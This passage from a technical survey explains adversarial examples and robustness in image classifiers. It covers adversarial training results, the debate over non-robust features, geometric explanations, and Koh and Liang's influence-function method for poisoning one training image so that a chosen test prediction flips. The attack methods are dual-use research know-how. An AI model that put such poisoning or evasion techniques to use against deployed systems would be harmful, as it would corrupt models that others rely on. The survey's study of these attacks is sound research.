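Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a similar exchange, using a smaller network than Mądry's wide one:

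| ε in training and attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, attacked at 8/255 | 92.20% | 0.00% |
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% |

At ε = 8/255, using unaltered images for half of each training batch raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%. On MNIST, training with ε = 0.1 did not lower clean accuracy, and adversarial training improved it when there were few training digits.

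The theorem shows that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but not how much they conflict in photographs. It assumes that no classifier could be both highly accurate and robust, and people seem to be counterexamples. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people make many mistakes on standard image collections, and that networks may beat them on some tasks by using brittle patterns that people ignore. They also found that the gradients of robust networks match what people see in images better than the gradients of ordinary networks do. The accuracy gap later narrowed, which suggests that at least part of the early loss came from small networks and too little data.

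### The cost in data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt and colleagues argued that robust learning can need more examples than ordinary learning. An observation by Tsipras and colleagues helps explain why. In N tosses of a fair coin, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about √N. Similarly, in a training set of N images, a pixel unrelated to the label will still correlate slightly with it by chance. The classifier gives that pixel a small weight, and an attacker can change thousands of such pixels so that their small effects add up. Each accidental correlation shrinks only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data.

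The most robust networks have therefore needed far more than CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained their best network on 500 million samples, most of them images from a generative model. The network classified 93.68% of clean images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

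### Networks that ignore real changes

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer everywhere in the perturbation set, which is a mistake if some of the altered images show something else. Mądry and colleagues remark that with ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn any image a uniform grey. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) asked whether the limits researchers use on MNIST are already too large.

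They took test digits and, for each, looked for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts. They used the difference between the two to alter the original within the ℓ∞ limit. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automatic method succeeded on 21% of digits at ε = 0.3 and 37% at ε = 0.4. The alterations made by hand succeeded on 88% at ε = 0.4.

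A good classifier should change its answer on these digits, as people did. On the successful automatic alterations at ε = 0.3, an ordinary network gave people's new label 33% of the time, while a network given Mądry's adversarial training never did. Networks trained with larger values of ε agreed with people less often, and agreement had already fallen somewhat at values below 0.1.

A mathematical guarantee does not prevent this failure. One network was proven to keep at least 87% accuracy on the test set under any attack at ε = 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the 100 automatic alterations at that limit, in line with the proof, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the alterations made by hand. The proof was correct, but it assumed that the original label stayed correct throughout the perturbation set.

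A smaller ε doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a given 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, while a harmless change in the thickness of the strokes has size 0.5. A network that resists only changes below 0.3 may still fail on the thicker 3, and one that resists all changes up to 0.5 will label the 5 as a 3. To avoid both errors, researchers would need a measure of distance that always places images of the same thing closer together than images of different things. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

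These experiments used only digits, and the limit of 0.3 on MNIST is about ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks were robust to such large changes. As networks improve on photographs, the same problem should begin to appear there, and it seems to have.

### The state of the record

Bunzel's *VanillaBench* compares the clean accuracy of each network on RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. It covers 186 networks in four settings. The last two columns give the average difference in percentage points.

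| Setting | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against an ordinary network of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 |

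CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The last column is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary classifiers also have better designs. It is approximate, because Bunzel had to use the accuracy of a related design for about half of the networks. With exact matches only, the difference on CIFAR-100 shrinks to about 14 points, and the others hardly change.

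The best networks do better than these averages. The current leader on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. It uses MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. On ImageNet, the leader has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes than CIFAR-10, the leader has 75.13% clean and 44.78% robust accuracy, so even the best network misclassifies most attacked images.

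*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson's network first on CIFAR-10. The MeanSparse entry has the same architecture and scores about 1.6 points higher, so Bunzel's ranking seems more complete. According to Bunzel, the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore rose from about 46% to about 75% in seven years, even though the test became harder, and the public record has not changed since.

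### Whether more computation will close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far the existing method can go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million artificial images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the results. For images of perfect quality, the main formula is

loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last one, E, remains however large they become.

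The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount, beat it by about one point. The fit also predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful chips of 2024. The largest runs in the study used a little over 10²¹ operations.

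The forecast is uncertain because it extrapolates a billion times beyond the data and assumes today's training method. MeanSparse has already gained more than a point without a larger training run. Still, the forecast is good evidence that scale alone cannot realistically close the gap.

The 90% ceiling was odd because people are supposed to be unaffected by such small changes. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore asked three members of their team and the language model GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered so that their best network misclassified them. They judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed the object named in its label. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them after it was altered.

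If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. That agreement may be partly luck, because the three people knew what the study was about. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same pictures before any attack, so not all of their errors came from the alterations. The evidence from the invalid images is stronger. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose to 96.46%. Some of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, perhaps six points, therefore comes from faults in the test, and a network that scored 100% on it would have to misidentify some of the pictures.

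### Robustness outside the perturbation set

Critics of adversarial training say that it protects only against the changes someone thought to include in S. This is largely true of the size of a change. The accuracy of Mądry's MNIST network dropped sharply just above ε = 0.3, the value used in training, and Tramèr and colleagues describe its robustness at 0.4 as very small. The network's thresholds help explain the sudden drop, because they completely block changes up to a certain size and don't block larger ones at all. The network did resist fairly large changes measured in the ℓ2 norm, although it wasn't trained on them. But Mądry and colleagues measured this resistance with PGD, which needs a gradient that the thresholds flatten, so the true resistance may be lower.

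Results are similar for other kinds of change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over photographs. People still recognised the objects more than 93% of the time, while several networks did badly. A network trained further on such images also resisted patterns with new shapes, but not patterns in new colours.

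Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 existing image models, trained with many different methods, against visible changes such as patterns, blur and artistic styles. The attack success rate was about 13 percentage points lower for models ten times larger, and about 3 points lower for models trained on ten times more data. These two effects overlap because the larger models also tended to have more training data. General improvements in image models seem to help against visible changes not designed for a particular network. They do not replace adversarial training against a worst-case search, which the study did not attempt.

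The small perturbation set is usually defended as a minimum requirement, since a classifier that fails when no pixel changes by more than 3% of its range is unlikely to be safe against an attacker with more freedom. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and call the problem a toy one that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They say that careless testing has often held back progress and that researchers still don't fully understand why the vulnerability exists.

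They expect progress to be slower still for language models. Every symbol in the min-max formula has a definite meaning for photographs, but not for language models. An attacker may type anything, so there is no agreed perturbation set S, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful, so there is no agreed loss L. Text also changes in whole words or characters, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks than they are with pixels. Adversarial training needs an automatic search that it can run millions of times, but at the time, people writing attacks by hand still found worse failures than automatic searches did.

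## A classifier trained on mislabelled adversarial images, and the dispute over causes

Tsipras and colleagues had proved that, in a problem they designed, a classifier can gain accuracy from patterns that a tiny perturbation reverses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for such patterns in real photographs. They trained a network on pictures, nearly all of which seemed mislabelled, and it learned to classify ordinary pictures correctly. Researchers still disagree about how much of networks' vulnerability to small perturbations this result explains.

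### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst change in the perturbation set Δ:

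E[ min_{δ ∈ Δ} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push this second average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the robust feature scores 0.90 by the first formula, and the average of the weak features scores 0.95. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 lowers these scores to 0.84 and −0.95. Ordinary training uses only the scores before the attack, which favor the average.

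### Training pictures rebuilt from robust features

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinary network more robust. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with the help of an adversarially trained network. That network bases its decision on features, which are the numbers in its last layer before the output. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until the network computed nearly the same features for it as for x. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as they were in the random starting image, so they no longer help to predict the label.

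They then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 images, with attacks limited in the ℓ2 norm:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
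| Ordinary, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row never saw an adversarial example, yet it kept 48% accuracy under an attack that left the ordinary network with 4%. The last row shows that rebuilding the pictures isn't enough by itself, since the features must come from a robust network. Longer attacks, of up to 2,500 steps, lowered the accuracy by at most two points.

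Training on the rebuilt images gives a network only part of the robustness that adversarial training does, partly because these images differ from real photographs. One network had 48.27% robust accuracy on normal test images but 62.49% on unseen test images rebuilt in the same way.

### Pictures that seem mislabelled

The other experiment kept the non-robust features but made the visible content of the images misleading. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network, then used PGD to alter each training image so that the network gave it a chosen target label. The changes stayed within 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, which for a CIFAR-10 image typically means changing each pixel value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale. They labelled each altered image with its target label, trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their true labels.

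In one version they chose the target at random. In the other they always used the next class in the list, so they labelled every picture of a bird "cat" and every picture of a cat "deer". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine groups of animals.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
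| Altered images, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the harder test because a network could fit its training labels by learning to call bird-shaped things cats, and would then get almost every real test image wrong. The network did this to some extent, giving the next class on 16.2% of test images. But it gave the true class on 43.7%, so it had relied more on the faint pattern that PGD added than on the visible animal.

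Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network. Small changes hardly affect such a network's answers, so these perturbations should add little that is useful. The network trained on the resulting images gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%.

The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar data can learn the same non-robust features, so a change that reverses those features should fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the next-class set, and the original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from that set. The result counts against Tanay and Griffin's view that adversarial examples come from overfitting, because a quirk of one training set would not help a network classify new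 images.

The altered images are also an example of imperceptible changes to a training set producing a different model. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, pointed out that an attacker wouldn't need to change the labels. Class names are arbitrary, so renaming the classes in the next-class experiment gives an equivalent experiment. If an attacker alters each picture towards the next class but keeps its correct label, the trained network should give the previous class 43.7% of the time, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer. Nakkiran derived this from the symmetry without running the experiment, but the reasoning seems sound.

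### A case with an exact solution

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a problem in which the inputs of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with means μ and −μ and the same spread. The best classifier adds up the coordinates, weighting coordinate i by μᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Their weights are 4 and about 111. A typical input from the positive class scores 15, and moving the second coordinate down by 0.2 lowers the score to −7.

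Training against an attacker with an ℓ2 limit has the effect of replacing each variance σᵢ² by a larger one,

½σᵢ² + 1/λ + √(σᵢ²/λ + ¼σᵢ⁴),

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's limit. With 1/λ = 0.1, the weights become 2.3 and 0.9, and the same attack lowers the score only from 2.43 to 2.25. Vulnerability here comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. A move of 0.2 is small to the attacker, but along the second coordinate it is nearly seven standard deviations.

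The robust classifier in this problem is less accurate on clean data. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate, fragile one instead. Non-robust features alone therefore don't imply the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019. The original team replied to all six in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

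One objection was that the altered images might contain faint traces of robust features. Altering an image towards "cat" could slightly strengthen features that people also use to recognise cats, and if the labels are otherwise random, even a slight trace helps predict them. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-label experiment. The team replied that they had designed the next-class set to address this, since its robust features are strongly associated with the wrong label.

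In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was in effect copying the old one, whose answers had determined the labels. The team agreed but did not consider this an objection. The new network often had a different design, so it could not be copying the old one's weights. It could only be copying features, and features that were useless on real images would not have produced a good classifier.

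Nakkiran's own experiments were the most serious challenge. He noted that a PGD attack from "dog" to "plane" may turn the picture bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and a blue tint helps other networks recognise planes too. To avoid such side effects, he trained ten more networks and looked for changes that made the attacked network f give the target label while the ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, kept giving the true one. The search minimised

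loss(f, x, target) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x, true label).

He then repeated the next-class experiment on CIFAR-10 with both kinds of attack, using limits of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 2.5 in the ℓ2 norm:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a newly trained network | Network trained on the altered images gives the true class | Gives the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
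| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack almost always fools the network it targets but almost never fools another. A network trained on his images learns only to match the visible animal to its shifted label. These adversarial examples exploit flaws in one network, which participants in the debate call "bugs".

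Nakkiran also built a problem in which the data contain no fragile pattern. Each image is entirely black or white, with a little noise on each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. If pixel values centre on −1 and +1, a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a deep network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Fitting the wrong labels required the network's output to change very sharply over short distances.

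Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing a network's bugs would therefore not remove the problem. They had compared how well adversarial images transfer between networks with how much a classifier learns from them, and they added Nakkiran's images to this comparison. The result fit the existing trend, since the images did not transfer and a classifier trained on them learned nothing.

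By the end, the two sides agreed about most of this. Bugs and features both exist, and the usual attacks find features because the gradient points to whatever the network uses. The evidence for how strongly networks prefer non-robust features is weaker. In the team's own experiment, the network relied more on the faint pattern than on the visible animal (43.7% to 16.2%), but in Nakkiran's ℓ∞ version with ordinary PGD, it relied more on the animal (40.4% to 23.7%). The definition of a non-robust feature is also too loose. Nakkiran observed that every dataset contains non-robust features under this definition, because someone can add a fragile, useless term to any robust feature. The definition doesn't exclude such features, but the experiments rule them out as the explanation, because a network trained on the next-class images would then learn nothing about the true classes.

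### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Other explanations rely on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task whose data distribution is known exactly. Each input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere it is on. They trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors on 20 million more. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

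They proved that this is nearly unavoidable for a classifier that makes any errors at all. If a share μ of the inner sphere is misclassified, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

d = Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used for a flat boundary, with 1/√n as the size of the noise. The errors are as far as possible from everything else when they form a single cap, like the ice around a pole. In many dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, and a cap that covers even a small share of the surface has to reach nearly that far.

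With n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises this limit only to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on various amounts of data, and those whose error rates they could measure came close to the limit.

One of the designs computed a weighted sum of squares, Σ αᵢzᵢ², and compared it with 1, where the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. Its boundary was an ellipsoid, and it classified every point correctly if all 500 weights were between 0.59 and 1. Training on 50 million points produced such weights, so the network had no adversarial examples, unlike the more general network trained on just as many points. When trained on one million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of its weights were outside the range. On a typical point every zᵢ²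 is about 1/500, so the sum is close to the average weight, and errors in individual weights cancel out. An attacker can stop them cancelling by moving the point towards an axis whose weight is wrong.

Even when they started this network from correct weights, further training soon brought the adversarial examples back, because it lowered the average loss by moving some weights out of the range. Choosing the right form therefore helped with robustness here, but only with enough data, and excellent test accuracy did not show whether there was enough.

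The spheres may not resemble photographs closely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images do not fill a sphere evenly. Ilyas and colleagues point out that adversarial training produces fairly robust image classifiers, so no geometric barrier can be absolute. There is no absolute barrier for the spheres either, since *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gives a nearly perfect classifier for them even under attack.

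### Networks that have learned nothing yet

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves a theorem about convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, as do most of the image classifiers in these experiments. "Most" in the title refers to networks with random weights, as they are before training, so the result involves no training data. When such a network has two classes, the sign of its output score gives the label. The theorem states that, with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step of a fixed length reverses the sign.

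The outline of the proof is short. With high probability,

1. the score at the image is no larger than some constant a;
2. the gradient there has a length of at least C;
3. the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C.

Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the score at a rate of at least 2C/3 throughout. The total drop is at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score changes sign. Neither a nor C depends on the number of pixel values d, but the length of a typical image grows as √d, so the change relative to the image shrinks as 1/√d. For a CIFAR-10-sized image, the relative change is about 1/55 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

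The proof assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers, that the layers don't widen much from one to the next, and that the activation function (the operation applied to each number between layers) is smooth. The last assumption excludes ReLU, the most common activation function, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold for it too.

Features of the data can't cause an untrained network's weakness, because the network has not seen any data. But an untrained network has not learned to give correct answers that a small change could make wrong. Training on the images that Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt made ordinary networks partly robust, so training can remove at least some of the weakness a network starts with.

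### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) studied the set of all possible images to which a network gives a particular class a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it for "cat", they start from random noise, change the pixels to raise the probability of "cat", and stop when it passes 90%.

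They measured the number of dimensions of these samples in two ways. One, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10, and the second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. Almost all the images that the network classifies as "cat" look like noise to a person.

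To connect dimension with vulnerability, they derived a formula for a simplified case. Suppose that the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and choose its centre and a starting image at random, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from the image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²,

where R is the root-mean-square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the image must cover this whole difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the image typically starts at a distance of √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid already reaches out to about R.

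For D = 3,072 and a region of 20 dimensions, the squared distance is about 509. For 3,060 dimensions, with radii spread evenly between 6 and 30 as in their simulation, the formula gives about 13. Salvatore and colleagues, however, quote a figure of about 50 for a region with all 3,072 dimensions. All three figures are well above 3, the largest squared distance that the usual limit of 8/255 allows. The simplified model gives the direction of the effect but doesn't explain attacks as small as the real ones.

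As predicted, among 18 networks from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had regions with fewer dimensions, and random images were further from those regions. The most robust networks still had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio, or 25 times as many as real photographs have. In one of them, a person could recognise some samples from the classes with the fewest dimensions (80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses).

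CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, also had regions that filled most of image space. The region for a string of random letters had about as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

The correlation is clear, but the two measurements are partly dependent on each other. All samples start as random noise, which varies in every direction. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise, so a short distance nearly guarantees a high dimension. A high dimension is also not enough to make a network vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier distinguished images with a black right half from images with a white one. It ignored the left half, so the set of images it classified as white extended freely in half of all directions, yet only a visible change could fool it.

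Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features alone would not explain why the whole region shrinks in robust networks. They may be right, but the sizes of these regions are facts about how a network behaves, and several causes could produce that behaviour, including reliance on non-robust features.

### Attacks on robust networks that also work on people

All these accounts are based on the idea that people see something networks miss, but the difference is not complete. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people, given a choice of labels, guessed the computer's answer at rates well above chance for most adversarial images.

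Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether attacks designed for a network could change what people see. They altered photographs to fool either an ordinary network or one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 limit of 3. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine kinds of animal. The largest changes had an ℓ2 norm of 30, or roughly 20 of the 255 levels per pixel value. Changes of this size are visible but far smaller than the typical ℓ2 distance of about 130 between two such photographs.

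Changes designed for the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Changes of the same size designed for the adversarially trained network led people to give an answer other than the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target animal, within the same size limit, had no effect. Changing people's answers still took larger alterations than changing networks' answers, typically about twice as large as for a separately trained robust network.

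This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues well. If adversarial training removes the features that people can't see, an attacker has to use the ones they can see. The result doesn't show that people share the weakness of ordinary networks, which fail at much smaller changes. It is also debatable whether the people made mistakes. An altered picture of a dog that most viewers call a cat may have become a picture of a cat, just as some of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered became different digits.

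### Whether better training can remove the flaws

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on the risks of advanced AI, disagreed about how far training could remove flaws like these. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in any function it learns, meaning special inputs that look typical by the standards of the training data but break the labelling that people intended. He did not think that, by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning, anyone would have a competitive form of supervised learning by gradient descent that lacked squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence". He also thought that more computing power alone would not remove them, even in the largest amount the universe could supply.

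Christiano's best guess was that classifying every perturbed version of natural images correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought adversarial training would probably make a network robust to adversarial perturbations if the network was large enough and had enough data. He asked if Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

Christiano was right that robustness takes larger networks and more data. Both have contributed to the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2017, and some of the remaining failures are images that people also misread. According to the essay, the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues suggests that better methods, which may need more resources, can remove the squiggles.

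Yudkowsky's forecast has also held so far. Several companies now say they are trying to build general AI, and every competitive classifier has these flaws, even on images of 32 × 32 pixels. Bartoldson and colleagues' forecast suggests that more computing power alone will not realistically remove them.

Christiano's prediction concerned perturbations of natural images, while Yudkowsky's covered any input that a powerful search might find. A reader's comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that adversarial training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and the correct label for each altered input, and that neither exists for an attacker who may do anything. Networks trained against one kind of change have often remained vulnerable to others, so the results supporting Christiano's prediction do not yet extend to the search that worried Yudkowsky.

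## One altered training image that changes a prediction

Adversarial examples change a trained network's input but not the network itself. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked whether an equally small change to the training data could cause similar errors. They looked for an imperceptible change to a single training image that would make the retrained network mislabel a particular test image. Trying random changes and retraining after each one would take far too long, so they estimated the effect of a change in advance using influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s and 1980s.

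### How one example moves the fitted parameters

Suppose training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. To measure what one example z contributes, we give it a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε·L(z, θ) and finds new parameters θ_ε. Setting ε = −1/n removes z from the training set.

1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇R(θ_ε) + ε ∇L(z, θ_ε) = 0.
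2. The gradient of R is also zero at θ̂. Close to θ̂ it is therefore about H(θ_ε − θ̂), where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R.
3. Putting this into the first equation gives H(θ_ε − θ̂) ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying by the inverse of H and dividing by ε gives the rate at which the parameters move:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

4. The loss on a test example changes at this rate multiplied by its own gradient:

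influence of z on z_test = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

An ordinary average is the simplest case. The average of 100 numbers is the θ that minimises the mean of ½(θ − x)², for which H = 1. If the average is 50 and one of the numbers is 150, the gradient for that number is −100, and the derivative of θ with respect to ε is 100. Removing the number corresponds to ε = −1/100, so the formula predicts that the average will fall by 1. It actually falls by about 1.01.

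H measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. In directions where few examples constrain the parameters, the loss rises slowly, so a gradient of the same size moves the parameters further. Examples that the model fits badly also have larger gradients, so outliers tend to have more influence.

To alter an image rather than remove it, shift its weight of 1/n from z to the altered version. For a small change δ, the parameters move by about

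−(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇ₓ∇_θ L(z, θ̂)] δ.

Multiplying by the test image's gradient gives one number for each pixel value of the training image, which shows how to change that value to raise the loss on the test image. The fast gradient sign method uses the same kind of list, but for the pixels of the image the network will get wrong rather than those of a training image.

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian, H, with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang closely approximated H⁻¹ times a list of numbers without building H, by repeatedly multiplying H by such lists. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient.

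They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the two had a correlation of 0.86, even though training had not reached a minimum of the loss.

### Dogs, fish and 1,800 training images

For the attack, Koh and Liang took an Inception v3 network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its top layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. The retrained network classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

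They then attacked each of the 591 test images separately. They moved the pixels of a training image a small step in the direction the influence formula gave, retrained the top layer, and repeated this up to 100 times. Every pixel value had to keep rounding to the same whole number from 0 to 255, so the image would look exactly the same on a screen. Altering one of the 1,800 training images changed the network's prediction for the targeted test image in 335 of the 591 attacks, or 57%. Altering two changed it in 77%, and altering ten changed it in all but one.

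A single altered image could also change several predictions at once. When the researchers targeted 30 photographs of Koh's dog, altering one training picture flipped the predictions for 16 of them. That picture contained both a dog and a fish, and the network's confidence was lowest on it, at 77%. The next lowest was 90%.

In pixel space, the altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. But they moved about as far as that average distance in the features that the frozen layers passed to the top layer, the only layer being trained. The attack exploited the frozen layers' usual weakness to adversarial inputs by altering a training image. The top layer also received 2,048 features, more than there were training images, so few examples constrained its weights in some directions. The attack pushed the altered image along such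 directions. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training examples.

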